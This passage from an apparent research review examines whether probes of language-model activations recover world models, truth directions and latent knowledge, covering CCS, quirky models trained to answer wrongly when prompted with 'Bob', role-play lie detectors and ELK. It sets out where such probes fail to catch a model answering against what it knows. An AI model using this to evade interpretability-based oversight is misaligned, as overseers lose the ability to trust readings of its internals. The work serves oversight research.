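Othello-GPT is tiny, with about 25 million parameters. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with around 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on the next move.

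When the models had to give two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. After training on all the championship games, the error rates were 3.3–13.7% for one move and 21.9–37.2% for two. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't generally help, and often made the models worse at Othello.

Yuan and Søgaard also looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes. They used a linear transformation to align one model's activations with another's, and got similarity scores between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probing results. But two models that read the same moves may develop similar activations for reasons other than a shared, accurate board. The models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal next move 24–38% of the time. The comparison shows that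 different designs arrive at similar representations, but it is weaker evidence that those representations are correct boards.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for rare failures that average error rates can hide. They trained 24 chess models on six sets of games, using four training methods. In each test game, an adversary played White and the model played Black. The adversary had to make legal moves and won as soon as the model made an illegal one.

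The strongest of the adversaries looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. For an ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the results were:

| How White chose its moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model thought most likely | 17.2% |
| A legal move that made the probe's board as wrong as possible | 54.1% |
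| A random legal move | 67.3% |
| A legal move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

None of the 24 models always played legally. The rates are per game, which makes them look worse than rates per move. A model that has to make 70 moves per game and gets 1% of them wrong breaks the rules in about half its games (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5). But the adversary's success shows that illegal moves are easy to provoke in a model that rarely makes them when White plays the moves the model predicts.

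An opponent that spoiled the board the probe reads caused fewer illegal moves than one that played at random. If the model used that board to choose its moves, spoiling it should have caused more. The strongest adversary still won 97.6% of games against a model trained to predict both the board and the next move. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the boards they extracted had no causal role in the predictions of most of their models.

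This seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed a chess network's moves by editing its internal board. The results may differ because the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where a network is about to output a move and may no longer need the board. Karvonen found the most accurate boards at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. Even if a network doesn't use the board in its last layer, it may have used one in an earlier layer. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run the adversary against a probe on the middle layers and edit those layers in the same models.

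### A used board and broken rules

These experiments are strong evidence that some sequence models use an internal state that probes can read. In Othello and chess, changing that state changes the network's predicted moves in the way the rules require. But these edits test only how the network gets from a board to a move, so a network can use its board and still have an incoherent model of the game. It might get the board wrong when the same position is reached through a different sequence of moves, or misapply the rules in positions that are rare in its training data.

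This means that overseers who read a model's internals can rely on a reading most in situations like those used to check it. They can rely on it least in situations found by a search that leads to cases where the reading fails, as the search for plans does in ARC's vault. The chess adversary suggests how quickly a search can find cases that ordinary testing misses.

Board games are also an unusually favourable setting for learned world models. An Othello position consists of 64 squares with three possible contents each. The list of moves determines the position, and a known set of rules then determines every legal move. Language has no complete list of variables to probe for, and texts leave out much of the situation they describe. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its task needs, while language models always have less than they need. Language models are therefore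 more likely to rely on simpler substitutes for a world model. To play legal chess, for instance, a model can often look up where a piece last moved instead of tracking the whole board.

A small test on language models fits this caution. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next, and its compression score was only 0.21. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the score is little evidence about current ones, but it shows that the same gap can appear in language models.

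The games also leave out the part of the problem that worries ARC most, which is distinguishing what is true from what a person would believe. In an Othello transcript, the true position is always the one a careful observer would report, so an accurate probe could be reading either. In ordinary language the two can differ, because people often believe and write things that are false.

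## Does a truth direction track what a model believes?

In 2023, researchers adapted the Othello editing test to language models, editing whether the model represented a sentence as true instead of who owned a disc. They found a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones, and pushing activations along it changed whether a model labelled a statement true. Other experiments that year found directions that passed the same logical test as truth but tracked something else, such as a character's opinion.

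### Flipping the verdict

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a language model has one representation of truth that covers many topics. They compiled lists of short statements that Meta's Llama-2 models could very likely judge as true or false. The statements were about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They made other lists by negating these statements with "not" or joining two of them with "and" or "or". The statements in each list shared a topic and a sentence pattern, so they differed mainly in whether they were true.

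The researchers used patching to find where a model stores its judgment of whether a statement is true. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from a run that used "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. The model's answer changed when they replaced the activation at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the last token before the answer. They studied the end of the statement because the model has just processed the whole claim at that point.

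Their probe uses the difference between two averages,

*θ* = (average activation of true statements) − (average activation of false statements)

The usual training method, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. If the truth direction overlaps with another feature's direction, the direction it finds tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. Taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements avoids this when the other feature is equally common in both.

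Directions carried over between topics in the two larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, with both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama-2 model rates "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on lists of negated statements like this one.

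Finally, they added *θ* to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (*D*(edited false) − *D*(false)) / (*D*(true) − *D*(false))

where *D* is the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths. The test statements were Spanish translations, which none of these directions had been trained on.

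| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

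This is good evidence that the models use something along this direction when they judge a statement. The three methods classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had widely different effects in the smaller model. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on the probe's direction.

The last row casts some doubt on the claim that the direction represents truth. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text classified statements poorly but still flipped many verdicts. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true translations are also much more probable than false ones, though they list the result among their open questions. They also concede that their statements were too uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

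A truth direction could plausibly form because accurate passages tend to stay accurate, which is why Burns had expected models to track accuracy. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this in a one-layer transformer, using data that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. But training would favour tracking anything else that stays constant through a text for the same reason, such as the author's political camp.

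### The trouble with "not"

A few months before Marks and Tegmark's study, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a truth probe can fail badly on negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's small non-linear probe and trained it on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probe classified statements of scientific facts, a topic left out of its training, with 81–83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing.

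They then added the plain version of every test sentence and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but the probe still got only 53–60% right.

CCS did no better on the same material. Its loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but its accuracy was 50–57%. At two of the three layers tested, the probe's average output was above 0.96 for plain sentences and below 0.04 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect negation, which normalisation is meant to prevent.

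Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises it, truth is universal across plain and negated sentences, but the representation takes up two dimensions. In their model,

activation = average + *τ* × (general truth direction) + *τp* × (polarity direction)

where *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for plain sentences and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the general part contributes 1 and the polarity part contributes 2:

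| Statement | General part | Polarity part |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | 1 | 2 |
| Plain, false | −1 | −2 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −2 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 2 |

On plain statements, the difference of averages is (2, 4). That direction gives a true negated statement a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and a false one a score of +6, so it misclassifies both. With plain and negated statements together, the difference is (2, 0), which classifies all four rows correctly. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes better at classifying negated statements about translations.

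In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements about cities labeled almost every negated statement backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. The polarity direction therefore seems to reflect a stage in the model's processing of a sentence, and researchers can avoid the problem by probing later layers.

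That doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last few layers of a 60-layer model. But their probe was non-linear, and their statements were messier. One of them, that humans have five senses, isn't clearly true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also thought that a probe could be accurate without detecting a model's beliefs. They imagined someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what the uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Marks and Tegmark's interventions partly answer this objection, since they show that shifting the model's activations along the truth direction changes whether it labels a statement true or false.

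### One truth or twenty?

Burns's plan for finding a model's belief relied on having only a few truth-like features to choose from. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many directions could pass as truth directions in two of the models from the CCS paper, UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

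Roger first tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets. The scoring method raises their accuracy by reversing any probe that falls below 50%, but the result still means 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. CCS did better than random probes, and a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each dataset. He took this as evidence that CCS finds something the datasets share.

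Next he ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones so that it couldn't reuse the information they had used. On UnifiedQA, the first probe got 92% and the second 91%, and average accuracy dropped only slightly over 20 rounds. Combinations of these directions often worked as well. Including or excluding each of the 20 gives 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, whereas Burns had usually imagined two to eight.

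Burns replied that he cared how many of the directions were functionally different. If 20 probes sort statements into roughly the same two groups, it doesn't matter for his purposes which one researchers use. When two groups of points lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many boundaries at different angles will separate them, and he guessed that this was what Roger had found.

Two probes can have orthogonal directions and still classify every statement the same way. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies every statement correctly, and so does one that uses only the second.

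In Roger's last experiment, removing the difference of averages from the activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%, so a single direction contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use. Burns took this to suggest that there was functionally only one truth-like feature. But commenters argued that the result may be due more to linear algebra than to language models. Suppose that in the small example the first number represents what the model believes and the second represents what people commonly say. On questions where the two agree, the activations are still (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so removing the difference of averages still erases both numbers.

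Accuracy can't show whether two probes track the same thing either. Probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of questions, even if they track different things. Researchers would have to compare them on questions where the model's belief and popular opinion are likely to differ, and Roger's datasets weren't designed for that.

Roger found another weakness by applying the probes to questions outside their training data. Their loss sometimes exceeded 0.20, which is worse than a probe that ignores its input. These probes often rated both "yes" and "no" as true, or both as false, although averaging the two ratings usually gave the right answer. Burns considered this less important, since CCS needs no labels and researchers can train it on the questions they want answered.

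### Why consistency can't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes/no feature. Let *h* be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* for the "No" text. Its loss is

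(*h* + 1 − *h* − 1)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0 + 0

because one of *h* and 1 − *h* is always zero. No probe can do better, and the answer CCS reads from this one is ½(*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)) = *h*. A probe that tracks the number of letters therefore scores as well as one that tracks the truth.

A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Take any probe and choose any set of questions on which to reverse its answers. For those questions, replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. The consistency term becomes

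((1 − *p*⁺) + (1 − *p*⁻) − 1)² = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)²

which is the same as before. The original confidence term does change, because it favours low probabilities. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the smaller number goes from 0.2 to 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, and with that version the total stays the same.

The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A model's activations are unlikely to have a prominent direction for the number of letters in a question, but they might have one for truth. The theorems therefore remove one reason for trusting CCS, the argument that few features besides truth would pass its test. What CCS finds then depends on which features are prominent.

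The researchers made features other than sentiment prominent in film reviews, which they gave to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one experiment they ended each text with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and in many runs the probe instead identified the added word every time.

A more realistic experiment introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, the prompt gave a randomly chosen opinion as Alice's and then asked what the reader thought. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a contrast pair, one text agrees with Alice and the other disagrees, so "agrees with Alice" reverses between the two just as truth does. A plot of the activations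 showed two large groups for Alice's opinion, each divided into smaller groups for the actual tone of the review. The activations still contained the correct information, but the methods picked out Alice's opinion because it was more prominent.

In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, and the questions were about the topics of short texts. On texts about companies, where her outlook mattered, almost half of the CCS runs learned her view. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

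The Alice prompts were designed to distract, and a model trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when Alice was much more insistent. In the second experiment, the prompt also made Alice's opinion a sensible guide to the next word, since everyone copied her. This makes the result relevant to ELK, because a direction for the expected answer is close to what a human simulator would use. Farquhar and colleagues conjectured that more sophisticated methods would run into the same problem and find "simulations" of other people's knowledge.

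### Recall is easier to read than calculation

With the right labels, a probe can learn to ignore Alice, but the direction it finds may still track truth only for certain kinds of claim. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements that take different amounts of work to check. The simplest statements give a single fact, such as that Paris is in France. Harder ones list five cities and say how many are in a given country, such as Germany. The arithmetic statements range from "37 + 15 = 52" to equations with three operations.

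Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe rates every false statement above every true one. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers onward. A probe trained on counting across five cities reached 0.82 on that task. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check each one, scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

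The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could answer the harder questions. A model that can't count the German cities as it reads has no answer for a probe to find, so these results don't show that the models concealed what they knew. But the results do limit how much a truth direction can help an overseer, because working out whether a complicated plan has a harmful side effect is more like doing a calculation than recalling a memorised fact.

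The wording of the prompt matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the best truth direction became almost orthogonal to the best one without the question. At certain layers, probes trained without the question did much worse once it was added. But the question also helped some probes generalize. Those trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without it, and reached an average of 0.96 with it. Roger had earlier found that adding "That's right!" to the end of the text made CCS much less accurate at the last layer of GPT-J.

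Other experiments found that different kinds of question have different directions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed each direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions. They did this separately for school science questions, a biology exam and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions were nearly orthogonal. The science direction helped models choose correct answers on related exam subjects but not on TruthfulQA. Using a direction fitted to TruthfulQA to select answers there gave the correct one 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% when selecting the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

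Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent factual correctness and resistance to misconceptions in separate places. But the science direction may instead have tracked what an educated person would say, which is usually also the correct answer to ordinary science questions. It would then fail wherever a misconception is popular. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, someone who fitted a probe to ordinary facts would have had no warning that it would fail on misconceptions.

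*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues, also from 2026, that models have a spectrum of truth directions, from some that work across many domains to some that work in only one. Under this proposal, the angle between two probes' directions predicts how well each will work on the other's domain. This fits both Marks and Tegmark's successful transfers and the later failures. Researchers can measure the angle, but only if they have a probe trained on labelled examples from the second domain, and nobody has those labels for questions that people can't answer.

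### The answer-basin account

When the CCS paper appeared, Christiano suggested that a model probably has a clean feature for something close to what it is about to output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, developed a similar idea into a general account of what probes for correctness find. A model can express one answer in many ways, and Yu and colleagues call all the continuations that give the same answer its "basin". The mass of an answer *a* is their total probability,

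*m*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | question), summed over every continuation *y* that gives the answer *a*

If a model replies "Canberra" with probability 0.3, "It's Canberra" with 0.2 and "Sydney" with 0.4, the answer Canberra has a total probability mass of 0.5 and Sydney has 0.4. On this account, the direction a probe finds ranks answers by mass, and it appears to track correctness because the model usually gives correct answers more mass.

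To test this, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to score correct answers above wrong ones. They trained one set on questions where the correct answer had more mass than the wrong one, and the other on questions where it had less. On new questions, the first set was more accurate than a baseline that used the model's own probabilities, and the second was less accurate. They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which had more mass. Although the training data for these probes contained no correct answers, they identified correct answers more often than the baseline did on two sets of questions.

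Interventions followed the same pattern. The researchers built a vector meant to push a model towards correct answers and added it to the activations. It pushed the model towards whichever answer already had more probability, whether or not that answer was correct.

Marks and Tegmark's control for probable text doesn't rule this account out, because it tested only how probable the wording was. "Paris is not in France" is probable text, but a model asked whether it is true would presumably put most of its probability on "no". If the account is right, the output of a correctness probe mostly matches the answer the model was already likely to give. Such a probe could still detect a wording error in an answer, but it would be least useful when the model's answer differs from what it knows, the case ELK is about.

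*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model's activations contain something related to truth that doesn't simply follow the probability of the next answer. Some of the probe training data consisted of yes/no questions with an instruction always to give the factually wrong answer. The models put more than 99% of the probability for the two options on the wrong one, but the researchers labelled the answers by their actual truth. With these examples included, a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B learned to pick out the correct answer even when the wrong one was more likely. The probe could be detecting a belief or the answer the model would have given without the instruction.

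### Whose belief does the probe read?

Von Klinski and colleagues designed their probe for role-play. For example, they told models to play a staunch conspiracy theorist and asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The character says yes, while the same model in its usual role as an assistant says no. The researchers inserted both answers after the conspiracy theorist's instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the character. They repeated this with 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a wizard.

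In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained like Marks and Tegmark's, on plain and negated statements, had an AUROC of 0.61. Training it on statements in chat format raised that to 0.89, and the new probe reached 0.98. Another test showed that the two older truth probes had been tracking obedience to instructions. The model was asked to work out 7 + 6 and put its answer in square brackets, and each probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The older probes scored 0.07 and 0.11, so they almost always rated the obedient answer higher. The new probe scored 1.00, which isn't surprising because its training data had separated truth from obedience. The researchers expect that other misleading correlations remain.

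They defined the model's "default belief" as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they discarded every question the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the true answer, the assistant's usual answer and a well-informed person's answer are all the same. The new probe can distinguish these three from a character's opinion, but the test can't show which of the three it tracks.

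*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a claim is rather than whether the model believes it, particularly for claims that people accepted in an earlier era. The direction that separated such claims from other falsehoods was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, which suggests that models represent whether people in that period believed a claim separately from whether it is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that probes do worse when researchers train a model to hold a hidden belief than when they just tell it to lie.

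The most direct way to separate belief from truth is to change what a model believes and leave the facts alone. *Social Priors* (2026) comes close. The researchers trained copies of a language model, Qwen3-32B, on texts that presented four conflicting versions of the world. They fitted Bürger's general truth direction on the original model, using only statements about cities and Spanish words, and applied it unchanged to the copies. It still worked on ordinary facts, with AUROC scores of 0.94 to 1.00. Its readings on claims about the four worlds depended on which world a copy had learned. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the claims lowered the readings for a copy's own world and raised them for the three it had been taught to reject.

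The direction gave different readings for the same claim in different copies of the model. This is evidence that it tracks something each copy has learned to accept, since a direction that tracked only objective truth would give the same reading in every copy. But the extra training also changed what each copy would predict people write, so a human simulator's answers would have changed in the same way.

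## Can probes recover answers that people cannot check?

To tell whether a probe reads a model's belief or its prediction of what people would say, researchers need questions that the model can answer and people can't. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions and people know the answers to 900 of them. A probe that reads the model's belief gets all 1,000 right, while one that reads its prediction of what people would say gets only the 900 right. But people can grade only those 900, so both probes score 100%. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) matters most for the other 100, since people can answer the 900 without help.

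### Correct feedback doesn't rule out a simulator

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of ARC's informal argument. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. A sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers during training also rewards honesty, but problems arise with questions outside the training data.

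Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label in the training data right. If the training method doesn't favor one AI over another that performs equally well, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's label, and so misses flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible in training predicts the engineer's label.

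The theorem covers methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour. It shows that training can produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. Experiments are needed to show whether looking at activations helps in practice.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The most direct experiment is by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, a model prompted with Bob's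 name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 41 = 74 true and 23 + 41 = 64 false.

This setup reproduces part of the ELK problem. The correct answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts but differ in Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to read either. In their main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

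They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where each term is an AUROC score. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts. On hard questions the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best probe reached 0.79, which is about three quarters of the way up.

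| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of averages | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all the questions | 15% |

Without the change in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. The correct answer is evidently still in the activations when the model answers as Bob, because a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts (0.862) did almost as well as one trained in Alice's (0.867).

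The last row counts against one of Burns's arguments. He had replied to Roger that CCS needs no labels, so researchers can train it on the questions they want answered. When Mallen and colleagues did this, CCS recovered far less than when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions. However, CCS was more predictable than labelled probes. If a CCS probe worked well on the kind of question it was trained on, it usually worked on Bob's questions too.

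The results also depended on the layer. Probes on early layers found little. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, but those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. A late-layer probe can therefore perform very well in training and then reproduce Bob's errors.

Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing a layer without seeing any of Bob's prompts. They take the earliest layer where the probe reaches 95% of its best above-chance performance on questions like those it was trained on. If the best AUROC is 0.90, they take the first layer where the probe reaches 0.88.

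They also tried a simple form of ARC's anomaly detection. They combined the probe readings from every layer, recorded how these readings varied on Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new example fell from that pattern. The best detectors, built without any examples of Bob's behaviour, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

### What the quirky models leave out

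The models had already learned to answer most of these questions before anyone introduced Bob. The fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and it may have added a switch near the output while leaving the earlier computation unchanged. That would explain why probes on the middle layers work so well. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model. A model that learned false answers throughout its training might have no intact copy of the right ones.

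Bob's errors, such as 23 + 41 = 74, are also unlike human errors. A competent person would answer Bob's questions correctly, so a direct translator and a human simulator would both contradict Bob. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a probe can disagree with people. It does show that a probe can disagree with the model's output, which counts against the idea that such probes only read the answer the model is about to give.

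Mallen and colleagues explain that they didn't test the probes in a subject where experts really struggle because they would have had no correct answers to grade the probes against.

### Hard for whom?

Testing probes on hard questions stands in for testing them on questions people can't check, on the assumption that the step from easy to hard resembles the step from checkable to uncheckable. But "hard" meant different things in different datasets. In the addition task it meant larger numbers, and in several of the language tasks it was based on how well another family of models, Pythia, did.

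Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a formula from educational testing,

*P*(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

and chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. These difficulties had little to do with most human measures, such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

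They then sorted each set into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels. It helped less at larger gaps in difficulty, and sometimes the models did worse than with no fine-tuning. Earlier work by Hase and colleagues had found that training on easy questions was nearly as good as training on hard ones, so the evidence is mixed. These experiments also tested fine-tuning rather than probes, and a probe doesn't change what the model can do. But the probing results are broadly similar. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did poorly on their harder counting questions, however they worded the prompt.

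How hard a question is for people is only weakly related to how hard it is for a model, so some questions that people can label will be hard for the model. Training data can therefore cover a wide range of difficulty for the model, which helps oversight somewhat. But people know the answers to all of those questions, so this doesn't help with the difference that matters for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is between questions people can check and questions they can't.

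The model may also be unable to answer some questions. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of solutions to school mathematics problems and political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and intermediate scores to the value judgments. None of the methods they tested, including probes trained on an easy task, did this reliably. Someone using such a probe on questions that nobody can answer might mistake a confident score for a sign that the model knows the answer.

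### Questions with a hidden answer key

Testers can check answers that people can't work out themselves if the correct answers are on record. For example, Wen and colleagues' method beat human judges at telling whether a man wrote a blog post, and testers could score both because records show whether each author was a man. But the method didn't use activations, so this result isn't evidence about probes.

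Researchers could test a probe on similar questions, such as ones about events after the model's training or about a mathematical conjecture since settled by a computer-checked proof. The most informative questions would be ones that experts had confidently answered wrongly, because a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, would give the wrong answer too. On questions where experts have no view, it might only be unsure. Researchers would also have to show that the model knows the answer, since a probe might fail because the model doesn't.

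The probe experiments described above don't meet these conditions. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still left for future work tests of whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

### Systems that did not learn from people

Christiano wanted a test on Go-playing networks, and the closest work to it is on chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though it had never seen a human game and so could not have learned them by imitating people.

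In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one, and looked for a direction that gave higher readings at each step of the preferred continuation. Of the directions that did, they chose one that used as few of the activation's numbers as possible. The method needs no human labels because AlphaZero's search determines which continuation is better.

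The researchers tested each candidate concept by finding positions that illustrated it and using them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that didn't suit this kind of teaching. They then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from grandmasters' games could account for them at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

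Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards, and all four improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

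Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, and a group that studied AlphaZero's moves from random positions would have helped to rule that out. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions.

The AlphaZero study is the best evidence so far that a direction in a network's activations can carry something that leading experts don't know. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study with Burns's argument for methods without human labels. But the study lacks several parts of the ELK problem. It treated whatever move AlphaZero chose as the "correct" answer. The researchers could show examples of a concept, but an overseer who asks whether the diamond is still in the vault needs an answer in words.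 The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully.

AlphaZero never learned to predict people, so its activations probably contain no direction for "what people would say". Experiments on such a network can test whether superhuman knowledge has a simple form, but not whether a probe would find that knowledge rather than human opinion when a network represents both.

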